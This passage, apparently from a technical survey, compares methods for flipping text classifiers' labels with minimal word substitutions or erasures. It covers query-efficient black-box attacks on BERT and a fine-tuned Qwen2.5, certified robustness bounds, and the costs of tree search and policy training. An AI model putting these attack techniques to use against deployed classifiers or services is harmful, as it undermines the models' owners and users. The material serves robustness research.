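The new search can restore a word that plain restoration cannot, because a different set of substitutes may make changing that word unnecessary. But the method stops at the first failure, so its result may not even be irreducible. If it were applied to erasure in the four-word example, the first stage would erase "funny", "great" and "superb", with "funny" ranked as most important. The second stage would put back "great" or "superb", lose the flip and stop with three erased words. It would never try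 "funny", the only word it could restore without losing the flip.

Zhao and colleagues tested TAMPERS on BERT and measured the average share of words changed:

| Dataset | Average length | TAMPERS | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 225 words | 2.3% | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Yelp | 129 words | 4.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Movie reviews | 19 words | 9.6% | 14.5% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
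| SST-2 | 17 words | 10.1% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 17.2% |

These shares correspond to about five words in the long reviews and two in the short ones. TAMPERS flipped between 93.4% and 99.6% of the texts, so its low shares don't come from failing on difficult texts. However, each attack had its own candidates, and TAMPERS could choose from two dictionaries. Zhao and colleagues also don't report the share of words changed after the first stage, so we can't tell from the table how much the restoration contributed.

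They report that TAMPERS took an average of 98 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 2,477 for a genetic attack and 1,495 for particle swarm optimisation. They give no query counts but name the number of queries as a limitation, since TAMPERS restarts its genetic algorithm from scratch after every restored word. Each generation keeps its best two texts and creates eight new ones, so a failed run needs about 800 queries. TAMPERS always ends with a failed run unless it gets down to a single changed word.

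### Shrinking a flip with labels alone

Attacks with access only to labels depend heavily on shrinking, because they have no confidence scores to guide them towards a small flip. Several find any flip and then shrink it. *OASIS*, by Chen and colleagues, runs three existing attacks of this general kind one after another on the original text, but doesn't shrink flips itself.

The chain runs HQAAttack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. HQAAttack starts from a flip and refines its substitutions and positions to reduce the change. VIWHard picks important words with the help of a stand-in classifier, takes substitutes from a masked language model and improves them with a genetic algorithm. TextHacker keeps a table of word importance, which it updates after each edit based on whether the label flipped. The three share 1,000 queries per text, and the chain accepts the first flip that changes at most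 10% of the words and has a similarity of at least 0.9. Chen and colleagues chose this chain with an evolutionary search that rewarded a high success rate and a low share of changed words on 100 movie reviews.

On a fine-tuned version of the large language model Qwen2.5, the results for the whole chain and for HQAAttack alone were:

| Dataset | Success, chain | Words changed, chain | Success, HQAAttack | Words changed, HQAAttack |
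|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 42.0% | 6.8% | 37.5% | 6.9% |
| AG News | 41.2% | 6.0% | 40.4% | 4.0% |
| Yahoo | 56.5% | 4.4% | 55.8% | 2.4% |
| Yelp | 64.2% | 4.7% | 61.3% | 4.8% |

The figures for Yahoo are hard to reconcile. HQAAttack runs first in the chain, so the chain should return the same flips for the texts that HQAAttack can flip alone. The chain's success rate is only 0.7 percentage points higher, and the extra texts would need more than 100% of their words changed to raise the average from 2.4% to 4.4%. Another chain that begins with HQAAttack flipped only 49.5% of the Yahoo texts, fewer than HQAAttack did alone. Probably either HQAAttack ran under different settings in the chain, or one of the tables contains an error. Chen and colleagues report the limit of 1,000 queries but not how many the chain used on average.

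The 10% limit allows only one changed word in a text of 10 to 19 words, so any flip the chain accepts there is a minimum flip. In longer texts, the chain gives no evidence that a flip is the smallest possible.

### What proves that a flip is a minimum

Shrinking a flip lowers the upper bound on the fewest word changes needed, but proving that no smaller flip exists also requires a lower bound. One can test every smaller set of changes and find that none flips the label, or use a mathematical proof to rule out many sets at once.

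Checking that no smaller flip exists sometimes takes almost no extra computation. Deletion ranking starts by deleting each word separately. In the four-word example, none of these four deletions flips the label, so no flip has fewer than two words. The ten evaluations used for ranking and restoration are therefore enough to find {great, superb} and prove that it is a minimum flip. Greedy search likewise tests single-word substitutions in its first round, so any two-word flip it returns is a minimum if that round covered the whole search space. Proving that a three-word flip is a minimum also requires testing all pairs, which neither method does.

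### The maximal safe radius

The mathematical approach usually works with distances in the embedding space instead of numbers of words. For a text x and a chosen set of word positions I, La Malfa and colleagues define the *maximal safe radius* as the largest ε for which

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with ‖x′_I − x_I‖ ≤ ε,

where N is the classifier's label, x′_I and x_I are the vectors at the chosen positions, and all other words stay the same. The points x′ include every vector in the space, whether or not it belongs to a word. Computing the radius exactly is NP-hard, so they bound it from both sides.

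Any flip that the tree search finds gives an upper bound. The lower bound comes from two existing tools, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones. Both tools start with a box containing all the vectors within distance ε of the original input, then bound each layer's output for every point in the box. If the original label still has the highest score in the worst case, ε is safe. The lower bound is the largest ε that passes this check.

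The difficult part is the activation functions, which bend. CNN-Cert and POPQORN enclose each of them between two straight lines, which are easy to carry through to the next layer. A tiny network shows why this helps. Suppose the score for the current label is

1 + ReLU(x) − x,

where ReLU(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise, and x can lie anywhere between −1 and 2. The label holds as long as the score is positive. The true minimum is 1, so the label is safe.

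A cruder method, *interval bound propagation*, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each part. ReLU(x) can be as low as 0 and x as high as 2, so the method's lower bound on the score is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, which is too low to certify the label. The method ignores that ReLU(x) and x depend on the same number. A straight-line bound keeps some of that dependence. ReLU(x) is never below (2/3)x on this range, so the score is at least 1 + (2/3)x − x = 1 − x/3, which is never below 1/3. This certifies the label, although 1/3 is still less than the true minimum. In a deep network, such gaps accumulate from layer to layer.

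### The gap between the bounds

For single substitutions in SST sentences with 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings, La Malfa and colleagues report an average lower bound of 0.007 and an average upper bound of 0.646, about 92 times as large. Both are in units of the embedding's diameter, the greatest distance between any two points in it.

Much of this gap comes from how they average. When the tree search found no flip for a word, they entered the full diameter as its upper bound. In SST, it found flips for 37.4% of the words, so the other 62.6% each counted as 1. Those words alone contribute 0.626 to the average of 0.646. The remaining 0.020, spread over 37.4% of the words, implies an average distance of about 0.05 for the flips it did find. The same calculation gives similar distances for the other datasets:

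| Dataset, GloVe | Lower bound | Upper bound | Words with a flip | Implied distance of those flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.007 | 0.646 | 37.4% | 0.05 |
| NEWS | 0.001 | 0.679 | 34.0% | 0.06 |
| AG News | 0.005 | 0.898 | 10.8% | 0.06 |
| IMDB | 0.018 | 0.951 | 5.1% | 0.04 |

For words with a known flip in SST, the ratio between the bounds is therefore closer to 8 than to 92, if their lower bounds are typical. The upper bounds in the table mostly reflect how often the search failed.

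Besides an imperfect search, the rest of the gap arises mainly because the straight-line limits are loose and the lower bound has to cover points that aren't words. An embedding with 50 dimensions is almost entirely empty, so the nearest point with another label may be much closer than the nearest word that flips the label. More dimensions make this worse. With the Keras embedding on SST, the average lower bound fell from 0.278 of the diameter in 5 dimensions to 0.002 in 100. The lower bound also shrinks as more words are changed. On AG News with GloVe, the unscaled lower bound was 0.04 for one word, 0.02 for two and 0.013 for three.

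A bound on distance can still give a bound on the number of words. If the safe radius at a position is larger than the diameter, no replacement there can flip the label. La Malfa and colleagues proved this for some words in IMDB reviews, with a convolutional network and a 10-dimensional Keras embedding of 88,587 words. If it holds at every position in a text, any flip must change at least two words. Such proofs seem to need small embeddings, though. With GloVe, the certified region is so small that it probably contains few substitutes or none.

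### Counting words from both sides

Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, bound the number of changed words directly. Their program first discards words that carry little meaning, and gives each of the remaining q words up to z synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings. It then tests all single replacements, all pairs and so on, until one flips the label. At stage p there are

C(q, p) · z^p

texts to test, where C(q, p) is the number of ways to choose p of the q positions. The formula in the paper counts the same positions in a different order as separate cases, which would double the work for pairs and multiply it by six for sets of three. A graphics processor evaluates many texts at a time.

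After each stage without a flip, the program also looks for a larger flip to use as an upper bound. It ranks the combinations it has just tested by how far they moved the confidences, and applies their best synonyms one after another until the label changes. It then shrinks this flip by restoration, first measuring the effect of putting each changed word back alone. Next, it puts the words back cumulatively, starting with the one that had the least effect, and keeps the version with the most restored words that is still a flip.

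A user can stop the program at any time and get both bounds. For one Yelp review and a convolutional network, the upper bound was nine words and the lower bound one after the first stage. The bounds met at three in the third stage, so the first flip, even after restoration, was three times as large as the minimum.

When the bounds meet, Sun and Ruan report the size of the minimum flip as the maximal safe radius. By their own definition, the largest safe number of changes would be one less than that. The difference doesn't affect the search, but it matters when comparing their figures with other certificates.

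They tested BERT (a transformer), a convolutional network and an LSTM. They limited short movie reviews to 100 words, with 50 synonyms per word, and texts from IMDB, Yelp and AG News to 50 words, with 20 synonyms per word. In a test on 1,000 sentences, BERT classified almost 900 correctly. The upper and lower bounds had met for more than 850 of those by the second stage, so the program established the true minimum within its search space for about 94% of the correctly classified sentences.

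The upper bounds are useful in themselves. On movie reviews with BERT, they averaged 1.57 words after the first stage, compared with 2.23 for BERT-Attack's flips and 3.15 for TextFooler's. On AG News, the program's flips averaged 3.67 words, compared with 5.96 for the best of the six competing attacks. But the attacks had different candidates and constraints, so the averages don't show exactly how far each was from the minimum.

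Sun and Ruan call the speed competitive, but the run times they plot for the movie reviews cover only the upper bounds. The exhaustive tests take most of the computation when a flip needs several words changed. Sun and Ruan say that long sentences and large synonym lists slow convergence, so they limited both.

### Guaranteed minimal explanations

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses a different kind of proof. It searches for a set of words that, if left unchanged, guarantees the label stays the same under any bounded change to the embeddings of all the other words. The best such set minimizes a chosen measure, such as the number of words.

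Every flip must change at least one word in each of these explanations. In the four-word example with erasure, keeping "great" guarantees a positive label whatever happens to the other three words, and so does keeping "superb". Any flip therefore has to erase both. In general, if a text has m guaranteed explanations that share no words, every flip changes at least m words. The smallest guaranteed explanation and the minimum flip can differ in size. In this example, the smallest explanation has one word and the minimum flip has two.

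*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) gives an algorithm for finding a smallest explanation. The algorithm collects flips and finds the smallest set of words that includes at least one word from each. It then checks for another flip that changes none of the words in this set. If there is one, the algorithm adds it to the collection and repeats. Otherwise the set is a smallest explanation, because any valid explanation must include at least one word from each flip in the collection.

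In the example, the collection starts empty, so the algorithm first keeps no words. Suppose the check finds the flip {great, superb, funny}. One word is enough to touch it, say "funny". With "funny" kept, the check finds {great, superb}. "Great" touches both flips, and with "great" kept, the third check finds no flip. The algorithm therefore returns {great}.

Each check is hard to compute when the classifier is a neural network, and the number of checks can grow quickly. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) reports that this algorithm often had difficulty converging on text classifiers when the permitted changes were large. The paper's alternative looks for the largest set of words that can vary freely without changing the label, and uses the remaining words as the explanation.

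*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) distinguishes an explanation with the fewest features from one that merely contains no smaller explanation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses the weaker standard for neural networks and requires only that removing any single feature breaks the guarantee. For guaranteed explanations, this test also rules out every smaller explanation inside the set, because adding a feature never breaks the guarantee. The test isn't enough for flips, because a flip can disappear when any one original word is restored and reappear when two are. A flip that passes the test can therefore still contain a smaller one.

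### Certificates for transformers

Bounds computed layer by layer have mostly been used on smaller networks. Sun and Ruan write that interval bounds are difficult to extend to large networks such as BERT. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) find these bounds overly conservative and say that ARC, a related method, loses effectiveness beyond two substitutions.

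Their own method uses a *growth bound matrix* M. Each entry M_ij is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input j, so a change δ in the input can move output i by at most

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

For example, if the entries for two inputs are 3 and 1, and a substitution moves the inputs by 0.2 and 0.5, the output moves by at most 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If the original label leads by more than the scores can move, the substitution can't flip it. Training adds the sum of the entries to the loss, which pushes the network towards small slopes. On IMDB, Bouri and Saoud report a certified accuracy of 84.3%, about 16.7% higher than with interval bounds.

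These certificates cover all combinations of permitted synonyms at once. A certified text has no flip in the search space, so there is no minimum to find. If a text isn't certified, the method can't be used to tell how many words a flip needs. The method applies to LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a newer type of sequence model, but not to transformers. *S-GBT* (2026) continues this work with a growth bound tensor.

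*Randomised smoothing* does work on transformers, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. It creates many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each and takes a vote. RanMASK, for example, masks random words. Suppose each copy of a 20-word text leaves two words visible. Changing one word then affects 10% of the copies, changing two affects 19.5%, and changing three affects 28.4%. If 75% of the copies are positive in a task with two labels, two changes leave at least 55.5% positive and can't overturn the vote, but three might. The minimum flip therefore has at least three words, whatever the substitutes are.

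*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models and measures the share of texts it can certify for each number of changed words. It generates 1,000 altered copies of every text and tests 2,000 texts per dataset, including movie reviews, news and mathematical problems. A smoothing certificate covers only the vote over the copies, so the model's ordinary answer may still change after one word change even if the vote is safe against two. The certificate also holds only with high probability, because the copies are a random sample.

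### Text lengths that allow a true minimum

For an ordinary transformer, exhaustive testing is still the most direct proof. It requires testing every change of up to k − 1 words to prove that a known flip of k words is a minimum. The following table shows how long that would take at 1,000 queries a second.

| Words that can change | Candidates per word | Two-word flip | Three-word flip | Four-word flip |
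|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | erasure only | under 1 s | under 1 s | 1.4 s |
| 120 | erasure only | under 1 s | 7 s | 5 min |
| 20 | 10 | under 1 s | 19 s | 19 min |
| 10 | 50 | under 1 s | 2 min | 4 h |
| 50 | 20 | 1 s | 8 min | 1.8 days |
| 120 | 10 | 1 s | 12 min | 3.3 days |
| 120 | 50 | 6 s | 5 h | 1.1 years |

With erasure, finding a true minimum of up to four words is practical even for a long review. With substitution, the limit is three words for most texts, provided the candidate lists are short, and four for a single sentence or for about 20 changeable words with ten candidates each. Beyond these limits, an exact answer is practical only in unusual cases, such as when a few guaranteed explanations share no words or the classifier was trained to be easy to certify.

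The difficulty of proving that no smaller flip exists depends more on the size of the minimum flip than on the length of the text. A two-word minimum in a 120-word review is easier to prove than a four-word minimum in a 20-word sentence. The time required also depends on the model's speed. If a large language model answers one query a second, and a text has 50 words with 20 candidates each, proving a two-word minimum takes 17 minutes and proving a three-word minimum takes almost six days.

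## What each method costs before it gives a good answer

A method converges when more computation no longer changes its answer. For a policy, this means that its erasure or substitution probabilities stop changing during training, while Monte Carlo tree search converges when it almost always picks the best branch. Someone who wants to flip a text usually cares about something simpler, which is how many queries the search makes before it finds its first flip.

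The first flip and convergence can be far apart. In the four-word example, tree search finds its first flip within ten tests, long before its visit counts concentrate on one branch. An erasure policy with a large contiguity penalty can converge without ever flipping anything, because leaving every text unchanged earns the highest reward.

### Rare rewards and noisy updates

When a reward depends only on flips, an erasure policy can go a long time without earning one. Suppose that one particular pair of words is the only flip, and that the untrained policy erases each word with probability 0.1. In a 20-word text, the chance of erasing exactly that pair is

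0.1² × 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.0015,

or about 1 in 666. In a 100-word text, it is

0.1² × 0.9⁹⁸ ≈ 0.00000033,

or about 1 in 3 million. Testing every single word and then every pair takes at most 210 queries for the shorter text and 5,050 for the longer one. A lower erasure probability helps with the longer text, but even the best value, 0.02, gives a chance of only about 1 in 18,000.

The assumption is strict, because larger sets that contain the pair often flip the label too. The policy erases both words in 1% of samples, whatever the length of the text. But in the 100-word text it also erases about ten other words in those samples, so a flip earns a reward of about 0.09 instead of 0.5, and learning to keep any one of the other words raises the reward only slightly.

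Rare rewards also make the updates noisy. If a fraction q of samples earns a fixed reward, the standard deviation of an update from one sample is about 1/√q times its average. For the exact pair in the 20-word text, that is 26 times the average. A single update would need about 67,000 samples to reduce the noise to a tenth of the average. In practice, training makes many small, noisy updates and relies on the errors cancelling over time. Sharing the policy's parameters across texts also makes each sample more useful, since a reward for erasing "superb" in one review makes the same erasure more likely in similar reviews.

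To reduce this noise, Li and colleagues use a second network to predict the reward and subtract this prediction, the baseline, from the actual reward. But when nearly all rewards are zero, the prediction is also close to zero, so subtracting it changes little. In the four-word example, with every erasure probability at 1/2, a baseline of 5/96 lowers the variance of the update for "great" by only 14%. In the 20-word text, the average reward is below 0.001, so the baseline would have almost no effect until the policy starts to succeed.

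A graded reward, such as the drop in the victim's confidence, has a larger effect. In the four-word example, 13 of the 16 possible samples then earn a positive or negative reward, compared with two under the 1/|D| reward. The average updates to the logits, again with every probability at 1/2, are:

| Word | Reward for flips only | Drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| great | +0.026 | +0.047 |
| superb | +0.026 | +0.047 |
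| funny | −0.005 | +0.028 |
| slow | −0.026 | −0.037 |

The graded reward gives stronger signals, but it encourages erasing "funny" when it should discourage it. Erasing "great", "superb" and "funny" lowers the classifier's confidence more than any other choice, so the best policy under this reward always returns the three-word flip. A graded reward can therefore speed up training, but it can also lead to flips that change more words than necessary unless it includes a suitable penalty for each changed word.

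### Where training can settle

Even with exact gradients, a policy gradient method is guaranteed to reach at most a local optimum, a set of probabilities that no small change improves. In the earlier text, erasing word a flips the label, and so does erasing b and c together. A policy that always erases only b and c gets a reward of 1/2. Also erasing a in some samples lowers the reward on those samples to 1/3, and keeping b or c in some samples lowers it to 0. Every small change therefore lowers the policy's average reward, although erasing a alone would give a reward of 1.

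Restarting from different probabilities may avoid this trap, but each restart requires repeating the training. Li and colleagues call their method's solution approximate.

### The guarantee for UCT

Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). UCT treats every node of the tree as a multi-armed bandit, with the branches below it as the options. Its logarithmic bonus comes from UCB1, a rule for a single bandit. Under UCB1, the loss from trying worse options grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials.

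The payoffs of a branch drift because the search keeps changing its choices further down the tree. Kocsis and Szepesvári argue that the average payoffs still settle, first just above the leaves and then level by level up to the root. Their main theorem covers a tree of fixed depth D, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a bonus multiplied by D. Under these conditions, the chance of choosing a suboptimal branch at the root falls to zero as the number of rounds t grows, at a polynomial rate, like a power of 1/t. They left out most of the proofs for lack of space.

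*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, 2019) calls the original UCT proof incomplete because of its logarithmic bonus, and proves the claimed property for a polynomial bonus instead. The objection, as *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) summarises it, is that the original analysis relied on independence assumptions that do not hold in practice. Even so, a logarithmic bonus keeps growing for a neglected branch, so UCT eventually returns to every branch.

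### How long "eventually" can be

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree on which UCT takes extremely long to find the best answer. At each step, the search can either stop and collect a reward or continue. With a depth of 20, stopping at the first step earns 0.95, stopping at the second earns 0.90, and so on down to 0. The search earns the best reward, 1, only if it continues at every step.

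Until the search reaches the end for the first time, every result it has found further along is worse than stopping early. It therefore keeps stopping early, and goes on only when the bonus for the less-visited branch is large enough. With the logarithmic bonus, m visits to one vertex on the path require at least exp(m/(2D²)) visits to the vertex above. Repeating this bound at each level gives a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the depth of the tree. A larger bonus, based on a square root, reduces the time to a double exponential.

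Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in these proofs and reached broadly the same conclusion. By their formula, the version with the square root needs at least 2^1024 rounds at a depth of 32, while a plain search through the whole tree takes about 2^32, or 4.3 billion. (They quote the figure of 2^1024 for a depth of 25, but their formula gives it only from 32.)

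This worst case is less alarming for text for two reasons. First, Orseau and Munos note that their bounds don't apply to a search that never revisits a finished branch whose reward is fixed, and a program that stores the classifier's outputs has no reason to query the same text twice. Second, the corrected bound for UCT contains no exponential at depths below 16, and the flips of interest usually change far fewer than 16 words. The main difficulty in text is the number of branches at each step.

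UCT can also do much better than its worst case. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested it on random two-player game trees, where the number of rounds it needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of leaves. Alpha-beta search, the standard exact method for such games, scaled similarly. But every move in these games added to or subtracted from a final total, so a good result in a branch was evidence that the branch was good. Replacing only "great" or only "superb" gives no such evidence, because the label doesn't flip until both are gone.

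### What the guarantee means for word substitution

La Malfa and colleagues rely on the 2006 result to claim that tree search eventually finds a flip if one exists. This guarantee is weak because any method that keeps testing new texts has it too. A text with 25 words and 1,000 candidates per word has about 10^75 altered versions, which is a finite number, so such a method will eventually test them all. Testing them in order of how many words they change will even find a flip with the fewest changes.

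La Malfa and colleagues' search also differs from the one in Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem because it scores each vertex by the largest drop in confidence, while the proof is about averages. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) replaces the average with a power mean, which equals the average for p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. This change required new proofs. The resulting error bound shrinks roughly as (log n / n)^(1/p), where n is the number of rounds. After a million rounds, this factor is about 0.00001 for p = 1 but 0.33 for p = 10, and for the maximum itself it never shrinks.

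The maximum still suits this task better than it would suit Go, where one lucky win is weak evidence about a move. Here, a large drop in the victim classifier's confidence comes from a specific text, and anyone can check the drop by querying that text again.

Even if the theorem applied in full, it would guarantee convergence to the branch with the largest drop in confidence, because that drop is the reward. In the four-word example, erasing three words gives the largest drop, so a search that converged perfectly would settle on a branch that leads to that erasure and would not favor the two-word flip.

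UCB1 is also designed to get good payoffs while still learning. A search for flips doesn't need this, because every query counts the same toward the total, whether or not it lowers the classifier's confidence. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best tree search even for its usual purpose, choosing actions step by step.

### Evaluations in one expansion

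The practical cost of the tree search depends mainly on how many texts it samples at each vertex. With La Malfa and colleagues' setting of 1,000 samples for each word position, the first expansion takes

- 25 × 1,000 = 25,000 evaluations for a text of 25 words, their limit for SST;
- 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 evaluations for a text of 100 words, their limit for IMDB.

The search must run these evaluations before any stopping rule can take effect, because the pseudocode checks the rule only between expansions. Sampling every pair of positions as well would take another 300,000 evaluations for the shorter text and 4.95 million for the longer one, even if the search skips repeated pairs.

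On small networks this takes seconds or minutes, according to the reported run times. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimate that a commercial service charges $0.50 to $1 for 1,000 queries of about 500 characters each. At that price, the first expansion for a 100-word review would cost $50 to $100, and at one query a second it would take about 28 hours.

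### Paying for each text or paying once

Tree search starts from nothing on every text, and so do the ordinary searches. A policy trained in advance has a large initial cost and a small cost per text, so it pays off only if it handles enough texts. The break-even number of texts is

N = (training queries) / (search queries per text − policy queries per text).

As an illustration, suppose that training takes one million queries. The real figure for the erasure policy is unknown. Suppose also that the alternative is a search that uses either 200 or 5,000 queries per text. The lower figure is within the range of 50 to 500 queries at which *PivotAttack* compares attacks that see only labels, and the higher one is close to what the widest beam search used on Yelp reviews. The break-even numbers are then:

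| How the policy performs | Against 200 queries per text | Against 5,000 queries per text |
|---|---|---|
| flips every text with 2 queries | 5,051 texts | 201 texts |
| flips half with 2 queries; the search handles the rest | 10,205 texts | 401 texts |
| flips every text with 100 queries | 10,000 texts | 205 texts |

A researcher who wants to explain a few dozen decisions should therefore use a search, while a company that tests a classifier on 100,000 reviews might need far fewer queries with a policy. This assumes that both methods change the same number of words. If the policy changes more, it uses fewer queries but gives worse answers. The policy may also need to be retrained, with new queries, whenever the victim classifier changes.

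Training a policy that still searches at test time can save very few queries. Training RL-ATTACK's top layer saved five queries per text on SNLI, so it would take 200,000 texts to make up for a million training queries. On one of the two MNLI test sets, the trained version used slightly more queries than the untrained one. Such training therefore has to be justified by higher success rates and smaller changes.

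Chen and colleagues leave training out of their query counts, on the grounds that they train against cheap models that run offline. This is reasonable if the policy works equally well on the expensive victim model, but a policy trained on one model may depend on quirks that another doesn't have. If each training query counted as a hundredth of a query to the victim, the 5,051 texts in the table would fall to 51.

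### Learning from queries already made

An ordinary search can also carry what it learns from one text to the next without separate training. Li and Yang observe that most attacks discard the results of failed queries. Their method keeps these results and uses them in two ways.

One method ranks the words of a new text with a logistic regression fitted to all earlier queries. The regression uses the words in a query to predict whether it flipped the label, and its coefficients show which words are associated with flips. The search changes those words first, which avoids the one query per word that deletion ranking needs.

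Li and Yang choose substitutes using the substitution that has lowered the classifier's confidence most so far in the current text. Subtracting the old word's vector from the new word's vector gives a direction in the embedding space. For the next word, the greedy version finds about 100 nearest neighbours and tests only the 30 or so whose direction from that word is closest to this one.

They tested both ideas on BERT with 1,000 texts from each of three datasets, using TextFooler as the greedy search:

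| Dataset | Search | Queries, original | Queries, with reuse | Words changed, original | Words changed, with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | greedy | 1,134 | 404 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| IMDB | genetic | 6,493 | 212 | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Yelp | greedy | 827 | 471 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Yelp | genetic | 6,137 | 187 | 10.1% | 12.1% |
| AG News | greedy | 357 | 188 | 22.0% | 26.6% |
| AG News | genetic | 3,495 | 177 | 16.9% | 20.1% |

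Li and Yang summarise the savings as a factor of 3 to 30, but for the greedy search the factor is between 1.8 and 2.8. The savings for the genetic algorithm are much larger but hard to interpret, because the original figures come from another paper and Li and Yang ran their own variant with a population of only about five. The greedy comparison is more reliable because they ran TextFooler themselves from its released code.

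The two ideas had opposite effects on the share of words changed. On IMDB, the new ranking alone cut the greedy search's queries to 430 but raised the share from 6.1% to 8.7%. The new choice of substitutes alone cut queries only to 829 but lowered the share to 4.2%. It also flipped slightly more texts than the original search, so the lower share didn't come from failing on difficult texts. For the smallest flips, the best choice is probably to combine the new choice of substitutes with the original ranking.

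When greedy search reuses queries, a trained policy has to process more texts to make up for the queries used in training. On IMDB, a policy that took a million queries to train and used two per text would need 884 texts to do so compared with the original greedy search, and 2,488 compared with the version that reuses queries.

Other recent work directly reduces the number of queries per text. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) also aims to reduce the one query per word that a greedy attack makes at the start, and predicts the largest reduction on long texts. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), which attacks detectors of machine-written text, limits the greedy search and the later removal of unnecessary changes to 0.3 queries per word each, so a 100-word text takes at most 60 queries. But a search that reaches the limit may have found no flip,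 or one that uses more word changes than necessary.

### The methods side by side

The query counts below come from different victim models and texts, so they are only rough orders of magnitude. The figures for deletion ranking, greedy, beam and population searches are for BERT on Yelp reviews with embedding substitutes. Where no measurement exists, we derived the number from how the method works and marked it "calculated". The enumeration row assumes a 20-word text with ten candidates per word.

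| Method | Permitted changes | Access needed | Queries per text | Queries in advance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure policy | erasure | internal vectors | 2 (calculated) | no measurement | at most a local optimum of its reward |
| Substitution policy trained in advance (RL-ATTACK) | up to three tokens | confidences | 13–16 | no measurement | none |
| Substitution policy trained on each text | substitution | confidences | 39–153 | none | none |
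| Monte Carlo tree search | substitution | confidences | no measurement of the total; 25,000–100,000 for the first expansion (calculated) | none | a flip, but only in the limit |
| Deletion ranking | erasure or substitution | confidences | 189 | none | none |
| Greedy search | erasure or substitution | confidences | 810 | none | with two labels, finds any one-word flip |
| Beam search, width 8 | erasure or substitution | confidences | 5,546 | none | with two labels, finds any one-word flip |
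| Genetic algorithm | substitution | confidences | 5,098 | none | none |
| Particle swarm | substitution | confidences | 20,279 | none | none |
| Greedy search with query reuse | substitution | confidences | 188–471 | none | none |
| Restoration of a k-word flip | undoing changes | labels | up to k(k + 1)/2 (calculated) | none | an irreducible flip |
| Enumeration by size | erasure or substitution | labels | 19,200 for up to two changes, 1.16 million for up to three (calculated) | none | a minimum flip |
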